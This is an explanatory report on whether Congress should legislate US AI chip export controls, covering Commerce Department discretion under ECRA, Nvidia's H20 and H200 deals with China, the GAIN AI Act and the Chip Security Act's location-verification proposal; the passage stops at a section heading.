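# Should Congress Write AI Chip Export Controls into Law?

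## What the law leaves to the Commerce Department, and the chip deals made under it

US export controls determine which artificial intelligence chips American companies may sell abroad, to whom, and on what terms. Developers use these chips to train and run AI models, and Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the chips at issue. The controls are aimed mainly at China, because American officials do not want its armed forces and AI companies to have the best hardware. No act of Congress specifies which chips may be exported to China. The president and the Commerce Department decide that under a general statute from 2018, and they have changed their decision several times since 2022.

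Since 2025, members of both parties have tried to write parts of chip export policy into law. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips end up, and the AI OVERWATCH Act and similar bills would set performance limits or let Congress review sales. The Trump administration has defended its freedom to license exports and negotiate deals, and Nvidia has fought several of the bills.

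### What the Export Control Reform Act delegates

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer for a particular use. Most goods leave the United States without one. For civilian technology with military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the list of items that need a license, decides on applications and enforces the rules. Under BIS regulations, officers reviewing an application are to weigh the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence.

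BIS also sets the starting point for each decision. Under a "presumption of denial," officials start from a refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers describe this as an effective ban. Case-by-case review has no such presumption. BIS can move a chip from presumed denial to case-by-case review by issuing a rule.

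The agency draws these powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, "War and National Defense." Section 4812 directs the president to regulate exports. Under section 4813(a), the Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and another of dangerous foreign buyers and uses. The Secretary can require licenses, attach conditions to them, suspend or revoke them, and create exceptions. The Secretary can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a license for a product it could previously sell without one. The law doesn't set a performance threshold for any of these powers.

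Section 4814 requires the president to rely on Defense, State, Energy and the intelligence agencies as well as Commerce, and section 4815(a) calls for their participation in licensing "as appropriate". Under a 1995 executive order, whose procedures Congress endorsed in section 4814(c), a department that is overruled on a license can appeal, ultimately to the president. Because the president decides the final appeal, interagency review is a check on BIS but only a weak check on a president who has already decided.

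ECRA gives courts and Congress limited power over export control decisions. Section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code exempts ECRA's functions from the notice-and-comment procedure required for most federal rules and from the ordinary provisions for challenging an agency in court. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but it has almost no way to challenge a license decision merely for being arbitrary. The president must give two committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations, with reasons, and the Secretary must report to Congress by December 31 each year. Neither requirement lets Congress block a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* points out that ECRA, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiration date. No deadline therefore forces the White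 House to renegotiate the law's terms with Congress.

Congress bound the executive more tightly in other parts of the same act. Section 4813(c) requires 30 days' notice to three committees before BIS licenses certain sensitive exports to a state that supports terrorism. The notice must explain why the sale serves the national interest and how it would affect the buyer's military strength. Section 4813(f) orders the Secretary to deny permission for activities that would materially contribute to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons. The act has no such notice period or mandatory denial for AI chips bound for China.

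### Changes of policy without a vote

The Biden administration used these powers on AI chips in late August 2022, when it told Nvidia and its competitor AMD by letter that they needed licenses to sell their top AI chips to China. Nvidia disclosed its letter in a securities filing on August 31. In October, BIS issued a general rule that required licenses for advanced processors going to China, whoever made them. The rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with one another, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and made computing power the main criterion.

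The Commerce Department measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The department's 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia then built the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, for Chinese customers.

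In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended license requirements to most of the world and set country allocations for advanced chips through 2027. On May 13, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS had issued and abandoned the rule within four months without a vote in Congress.

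### The H20 and the 15% share

The Trump administration had meanwhile tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it again used the letters that ECRA allows, to tell Nvidia and AMD that they needed licenses for the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, and sales stopped. In July the administration said it would approve H20 exports as part of a trade deal with Beijing. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) called this a rare case of security-related controls entering trade talks.

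A month later, on August 11, 2025, President Trump told reporters that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales to China in return for permission to make them, and had settled for 15%. He called the H20 "obsolete". AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308. According to one BIS official, some of the agency's career staff, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the press.

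The H20 deal led to few sales. The chip brought in about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of the company's results call. A 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million. Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

### The H200 and the 25% tariff

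On December 8, 2025, weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

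The rule caps a chip's total processing performance at 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This allows the H200 but excludes Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Applicants must certify that American supply is sufficient, a condition similar to the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. They must also show that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product, according to the press release of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also lists safeguards on remote access, meaning the use of a chip over the internet by someone who does not possess it.

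Almost no chips shipped for months. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after the rule assumed no data center computing revenue from China. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Washington had licensed a wider group of buyers, so a lack of licenses no longer explained why so few chips had arrived.

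Deliveries picked up in late summer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. The company's total revenue in the preceding quarter was $96.2 billion. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

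Another 600,000 or so were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Most of those chips cannot have been part of the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, because 600,000 chips for that amount would come to $4,000 each, a fraction of what an H200 costs.

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, who was standing in as chief executive after Huang's resignation, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, also reports that Nvidia stopped while it still had permission to sell. Huang has since returned to the job. On December 2 he was again defending licensed sales to China, but Nvidia had not announced that it would resume them.

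### Could the government charge for the permission?

Both payments raise a legal problem under the same sentence of ECRA. Under section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at Commerce under President Biden, cited that provision within a day of the August announcement and called the legal authority for the 15% share "murky", even if the share was a side deal outside the licensing process. The Constitution's Export Clause raises a separate problem: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

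The government could defend the 15% share by arguing that the words "submission, processing, or consideration" refer to an agency's handling of paperwork, and that a share of later sales is different from a filing charge because Nvidia would owe nothing on a license it never used. It could add that ECRA lets the Secretary attach conditions to licenses and that both companies agreed to pay. Its argument on the Export Clause is stronger than critics usually acknowledged. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and an H20 shipped from there to China without entering the United States is hard to describe as an article "exported from any State".

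The fee ban is the harder obstacle. The phrase "in connection with" is broad, and Trump himself tied the payment to release from the restrictions when he recounted telling Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something." A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses do not spell out the payment, which weakens a defense based on the power to impose conditions. If the payment is not a condition of the license, the administration needs another authority to collect it, and it named none. No court appears to have interpreted section 4815(c), so any prediction is a guess, but the critics have the stronger case on the text.

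The administration built the 25% payment differently, and these objections probably explain why. The money comes in as an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The mechanism has several steps:

1. BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, and only after a laboratory there has tested them.
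2. Nvidia must therefore bring China-bound H200s from Taiwan into the country.
3. A proclamation that Trump signed on January 14, 2026 puts a 25% tariff on such chips as they enter.
4. The same proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products and most other domestic uses.

The remaining charge falls almost entirely on chips headed for China. It is not formally a license fee or an export tax. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the charge would have raised about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of sales.

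The Congressional Research Service examined this structure in March 2026 and found each part debatable. If the laboratory requirement exists to make the chips subject to the tariff, its attorneys wrote, the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" when Section 232 authorizes the reverse. They also read "in connection with" as arguably broad enough to forbid a license fee collected under another statute. Sending the chips through an American laboratory also weakens the defense, because an H200 that goes from that laboratory to China is exported from a State. The Supreme Court has allowed charges on exports that pay for a government service, but a percentage of the chip's value does not look like payment for a service.

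Defenders of the tariff can reply that it might cover some chips meant for domestic use, and that a manufacturer could avoid it by making China-bound chips in the United States, which is the kind of shift Section 232 is supposed to encourage. Courts have also traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may have weakened that deference.

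The courts may never decide these questions. Nvidia and AMD could most easily show an injury because they pay the money, but they could lose the licenses if they won. Peter Harrell, who served on Biden's National Security Council, expected neither company to sue over the 15% share because they had "agreed" to it. He thought other exporters might sue if such charges became routine. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more confident that the courts would strike the arrangement down. The closest thing to a test so far is a suit that two Nvidia shareholders brought in Delaware in January 2026, in which they asked only to see company records. The Congressional Research Service concluded that, if no one sues, Congress's response may settle in practice whether the executive has this power.

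### The case for discretion

Speed is the strongest argument for leaving these choices to the executive. Chips change every year or two, and companies design around any fixed limit, as Nvidia did after 2022. Congress rarely acts as quickly as BIS did in November 2026. On November 16, BIS filed a rule requiring licenses for data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and the rule took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also added license requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because of diversion, in which legally exported chips are moved to places they were not licensed for.

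The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ECRA's defenders usually justify broad delegation by the agency's expertise, but in this case the agency said others had written the rule. The department can also act quickly to loosen controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

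The administration also wants to keep the power to relax controls so that it can bargain with them. H20 licenses formed part of a settlement with Beijing in 2025, and the H200 decision followed a summit. Former officials object to this bargaining. Kendler said the August deal showed "a sort of quid pro quo that doesn't belong in national security", and that the process might no longer treat companies equally. Harrell objected that agencies that collect money from licenses will want to issue them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records a related objection to such bargaining, that earlier administrations had refused Beijing's attempts to negotiate over export controls.

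These critics had worked within a system of wide executive discretion, which also produced the 2022 and 2023 rules. They object to using that discretion to make deals with individual companies. A published rule sets the same threshold for every exporter, but when a president and a chief executive negotiate a percentage, competitors cannot know what their own licenses will cost, and allies cannot tell whether Washington considers the chip dangerous. Two leaders of the House committee on China, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, objected on similar grounds. Krishnamoorthi argued that the government should forbid the sales if they were dangerous. The H200 rule partly answers this criticism because its conditions are public and apply to AMD as well as Nvidia, but the president had decided and announced the outcome before the rule was issued.

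Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers depend on American chips and the software that goes with them, American companies keep the revenue and the world keeps American standards. If those developers cannot use American chips, it says, China's Huawei gets a protected home market in which to catch up. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that to concede the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Kessler made the same case for the H200 rule, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ECRA gives the argument some support, because section 4811 directs officials to weigh the effect of controls on American competitiveness.

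Beijing has discouraged or limited purchases of the chips Washington agreed to release. In the summer of 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to release the H20, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. By the time BIS posted the H200 rule in January 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The first deliveries came in August, under Chinese import licenses granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing chose to create demand for Chinese chips even though Nvidia's are better.

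Huang can reply that years of American restrictions taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but it does not support the deals, which offered the chips after Beijing had already learned this. Chinese developers also seem to depend on Nvidia even without licensed sales. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips that the United States has never approved for China, possibly in data centers abroad. If that is right, it also counts against the controls, which failed to keep the better chips out of reach.

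Small sales are also poor evidence that the H200 decision was safe. According to James, the United States allows each buyer up to 100,000 chips, so ten approved buyers could buy up to a million. Most of those chips had not reached the mainland by November because the Chinese government would not let them in.

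## The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. If a company could not certify that it had done so, BIS would have to refuse the export license. The bill did not ban the sale of any chip outright.

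### How the rule would have worked

Banks and Warren submitted their text on September 2, 2025, as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress passes every year. The full text appears in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate passed the defense bill on October 9. Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues (2025) summarize the chip provision in *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*, and their summary matches the amendment's main terms.

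The amendment covered any chip that met one of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, a connection to other chips of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700.

The bandwidth test brought in the H20 despite its modest computing power.

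Exporters would have needed a license to send these chips anywhere except to countries on three existing BIS lists of partners. The duty to put Americans first would have applied to fewer destinations, namely countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo (among which the sponsors counted China) and countries that host or plan to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed state. The Director of National Intelligence would have decided which countries had or planned such facilities.

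Suppose a Chinese internet company wants 10,000 H20s and Nvidia decides to sell. Nvidia posts the price and quantity on a portal run by BIS, where American companies have at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms. If a university and two startups request 3,000 between them, Nvidia has to give them priority over the Chinese buyer, which leaves 7,000 chips.

Nvidia then applies for a license to export the 7,000. It must certify that it has no backlog of American requests for the H20 or a "comparable" chip, and that it cannot foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers. It must also certify that it is not offering foreigners better prices or terms than Americans get. BIS must deny any application that lacks the certification, and can still deny one that includes it after the usual review.

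The amendment's effect would have depended heavily on the words "backlog" and "comparable," but it defined neither. For example, it was unclear whether a Texas startup waiting for Blackwell chips would mean that Nvidia had a backlog of chips comparable to the H20. The amendment gave BIS 90 days to write "metrics and procedures" for deciding whether an export would create a backlog, and an administration that wanted the sales could have written lenient ones.

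The amendment also included a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that Commerce should deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

### Passage in the Senate and removal from the defense bill

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the chip language into a broader amendment on September 4, as Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported. The House passed its own defense bill without the chip language on September 10. Later that month, David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the provision. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared that the provision would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and conflict with the recent chip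 deals with China.

The Senate kept the provision and passed the defense bill by 77 votes to 20. That vote is weak evidence of support for the chip rule, because senators were voting on the whole bill. Leaders had placed the rule in a package of amendments. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes the package as noncontroversial, although the White House was already fighting the rule.

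The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, wrote to the leaders of both chambers in September asking them to leave the provision out, and Nvidia attacked it in public statements. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported on November 20 that White House officials were pressing members of Congress to reject the measure.

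On December 3, Jensen Huang met Trump and lawmakers in Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the provision out of the final text of the defense bill. The House bill had never contained the provision, and the White House had opposed it for more than two months, so Huang's visit may not have been the deciding factor. Negotiators did accept other limits on business with China. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that a measure restricting American investment in Chinese technology was set to go in. Trump signed the defense bill on December 18.

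In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks' office wrote in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* that the GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate and that the administration had adopted its "core principles" in the H200 rule. The statement did not mention the act's removal or any lobbying by Nvidia.

### The companies that wanted the bill

Supporters pointed to a shortage of chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that Nvidia had had more willing customers than chips since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes both Allen and the bill's critics. Warren said the bill would keep American companies, including small businesses and startups, from waiting behind "China's tech giants."

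The best-known corporate supporters were much larger. Microsoft backed the bill publicly and officials at Amazon's cloud business backed it privately, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also supported it. Microsoft and Amazon buy Nvidia chips in bulk and rent them out, and the bill would have given them a claim on any covered chip that a Chinese company was about to buy.

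A rewritten bill offered them more. Banks and Warren introduced it on November 6 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have let BIS designate "trusted United States persons," who could send chips to most countries without the usual licenses as long as they kept ownership and control of them. A trusted company would have had to guard against diversion and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could have held no more than 10% of the company. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) reports that the corporate backers favored this exemption. Unlike the rest of the bill, which would have limited when BIS could allow exports, the exemption would have removed the agency's power to require licenses for many American data centers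 overseas.

Meta and Google took no public position. Transformer reported before the Senate vote that none of the leading AI labs had published a formal statement on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, said labs were afraid of Nvidia: "They can move you to the back of the line." That is plausible, but MacKenzie had a reason to interpret the labs' silence as quiet support. Google also had less to gain from a better place in Nvidia's queue, because it makes its own AI chips.

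Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supports export controls. Some observers suspect that the company can risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses Amazon's and Google's chips. The GAIN AI Act only indirectly served the aim of keeping chips from China, since a seller with no American buyers waiting could still apply to export.

### The case against writing the rule into law

Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and likened it to the AI Diffusion Rule, as Malaya's *Nvidia says GAIN AI Act would restrict competition* (2025) reported. The trade group's president, Neuffer (2025), told congressional leaders that no company could honestly make the certification, because a single American who signaled interest in a chip could block its export indefinitely. He added that factories make many chips to order, so the normal production time might count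 as a backlog. He also warned that the bill would cover gaming chips, extend controls to more than 140 countries, and require sellers to publish confidential prices.

Neuffer had a good case against the September text, and the sponsors conceded much of it in November. Under their rewrite, a seller had a backlog only if a buyer had documented an order with a quantity, price and delivery time, and the seller could not fill it within standard lead times. The sponsors also excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centers, and limited the new license requirement to buyers based in countries of concern or owned by companies based there. They specified that sellers need not publish prices or customers' names.

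The rewrite did less to address Neuffer's complaint that Congress would "codify and freeze already outdated technical performance thresholds." BIS could add new technical parameters, but only after 36 months, and the bill gave it no express power to remove old ones. Old thresholds do less harm in a priority rule than in a ban, because American buyers lose interest in aging chips and the seller can then export them. But the November text made this less reliable by treating chips as comparable if they relied on substantially similar production or supply, so a backlog of orders for a new chip could have blocked exports of an old one.

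Other critics objected to first refusal however Congress drafted it. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that Chinese buyers would offer less if they knew an American could take the deal at the last minute, and that foreign chipmakers would exploit the public notices. Regulators could also second-guess a seller's forecast once a shortage had appeared. The article went against the position of two Brookings donors, Amazon and Microsoft.

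Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, made the free-trade case in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. He called the bill protectionism because it rationed weaker chips that he said posed no security threat. He argued that export controls had already forced American companies into "innovation in reverse," designing worse products for foreign customers, and had encouraged China to build chips free of American technology. New limits, he said, would cut the foreign revenue that pays for research. Howell was wrong to describe the chips as otherwise unrestricted, because Nvidia had needed a license for the H20 since April 2025.

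Giving American buyers priority would not necessarily reduce Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia earns the same amount if an American buys the chip on the terms offered to the Chinese company. Its sales would fall only if no American wanted the chip and Nvidia still couldn't get the license, or if Chinese buyers stopped ordering from Nvidia because it might cancel their orders. Both could have happened under the September text, which left "backlog" undefined. Under the November text, the risk depended mainly on how broadly BIS interpreted "comparable" and how Chinese buyers reacted.

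### Were American buyers going short?

The best-known evidence of a shortage came from Huang, who told investors in the summer of 2025, "The buzz is, everything is sold out." Nvidia later distinguished between renting chips in the cloud, where capacity was tight, and buying them. The technology analyst Paul Triolo made the same distinction and said that waiting months for advanced chips might be normal. In July 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

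On October 29, 2025, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that over the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for its processors, and not really of the processors themselves. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said the next day that power might be the bottleneck, though chips could become the bottleneck at some point. Yet both companies supported a bill based on a chip shortage. They may have wanted insurance against a future shortage, or the license exemption. Startups may also have been waiting for chips when Microsoft was not.

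Even if there was a real shortage, sales to China did not necessarily cause it. The H20 brought in less than 0.1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in October 2025, so those exports can hardly have delayed many American orders. But sales could have grown, and the bill was meant to cover future exports too.

Nvidia also said that H20 sales had "no impact" on its ability to supply other products, because Americans were buying different and better chips. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied that the chips shared components and factories, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead of H20s. Nvidia's argument became much weaker once Trump allowed H200 sales to China, because Nvidia also sold that chip to American companies. The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia to offer H200s to American buyers before selling them to Chinese ones.

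### From a statutory duty to an agency condition

The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports that, while Congress was debating the bill, some officials asked why it was necessary when Commerce already had the authority to control exports. The H200 rule of January 2026 supported their legal point, since BIS did not need a new statute to make applicants certify that American supply was sufficient.

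That condition and the GAIN AI Act both rely on a statement by the seller, who wants the sale, but the act would also have given American buyers a way to test the statement. A startup that saw a notice on the portal could have asked for the chips, and the seller could not then have ignored the request and truthfully certified that it had given Americans preference. Banks is right that the principle survived, but none of the conditions BIS announced in January gives American companies notice of a planned sale or time to claim the chips. An administration would have found that part of his bill the hardest to weaken by redefining its terms.

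BIS can also relax or drop the condition with another rule, whereas only Congress could have repealed the duty to deny uncertified applications. That flexibility has some value if chips become plentiful and the paperwork no longer serves a purpose. But it also lets an administration give up the protection in a trade negotiation without asking Congress.

The statute would have given American buyers little help in court. Banks and Warren placed their rule inside ECRA, whose exemption from ordinary judicial review would probably have covered it. A company could have argued that BIS exceeded its legal authority by licensing a sale with no certification, but it would have struggled to challenge the agency for accepting a doubtful one.

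Banks went beyond the agency condition with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he got into the Senate's next defense bill in July 2026. It would require the Commerce Department itself to certify to Congress that exports of less advanced AI chips will not undermine American supply.

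## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in China or another forbidden destination. It concerns what happens to chips after they are sold, whereas the GAIN AI Act concerned who could buy them first. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in the House a week later.

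### How much smuggling there is

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. The *Financial Times* later put the trade at more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. Supporters of the bill often repeat that figure, as the advocacy group FDD Action did in its *Action Alert* (2026) to House members.

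Court cases give firmer evidence of smuggling, but for smaller quantities. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H200s and older H100s.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York brought the largest case, which is still unproven. They charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. They said a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China. The defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working replica servers that carried the right labels and serial numbers, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods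 for AI Chip Exports* (2026). One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Prosecutors have not made such a detailed public case about Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, which bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers, because the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes." Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, also quotes Huang as believing that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Megaspeed's reluctance to have the boxes inspected was a good reason to stop selling to it, but doesn't show where the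 chips went.

The House Select Committee on China helped turn such suspicions into a bill. In April 2025 it reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, appeared to have used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips subject to U.S. restrictions on exports to China. The report did not establish how many of those chips DeepSeek had obtained illegally, since the company could have bought some before the restrictions applied to them. In May the committee's leaders, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, were among the House bill's original sponsors. FDD Action also cites a February 2026 Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

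Nvidia had long said it had no evidence of diversion. But on December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), he blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into computers. After his admission, whether smuggling happens is no longer in dispute, but he gave no figure, so the estimates of its scale are as uncertain as before.

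### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification can mean any technical check on which country a chip is in. The method that researchers discuss most relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance.
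3. The server measures how long the exchange took.
4. The verifier converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. It is probably closer, because the chip and the network equipment add delay. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio links can be faster than fiber. That raises the limit to 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out Hainan at either speed.

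A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be up to 4,000 km away over fiber, a range that includes Malaysia and much of southern China, or it could be closer if the message took a roundabout route. Chips near a border are even harder to verify. A landmark in Hanoi, roughly 150 km from China, would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border. Verifiers can combine measurements from several landmarks to estimate a position, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such network methods as "not sufficient on their own."

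The check works only on installed and connected chips, so it cannot track a chip in a crate. A chip that never responds may be in China, in a warehouse or broken. The check also does not show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents Blackwells in Malaysia, the chips would pass every location test, so remote access needs separate rules.

The equipment is fairly cheap. Advanced AI chips already contain unique keys, so manufacturers could add location checks through a firmware update. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue. These estimates exclude the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

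The evidence from tests is limited. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly for Blackwell first. A prototype shows that the chips can do the exchange, but not how often the system would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips, or how well it would resist a well-funded smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald accept that determined smugglers could distort the timing or compromise a landmark. They suggest a central registry of chips and a denser network of landmarks as partial remedies, and rate the method highly because evasion would still require money and effort.

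It would also have made the alleged Super Micro trick much harder. An inspector can mistake a replica with the right sticker for a real server, but the replica has no key to sign a reply with.

### What the House committee changed

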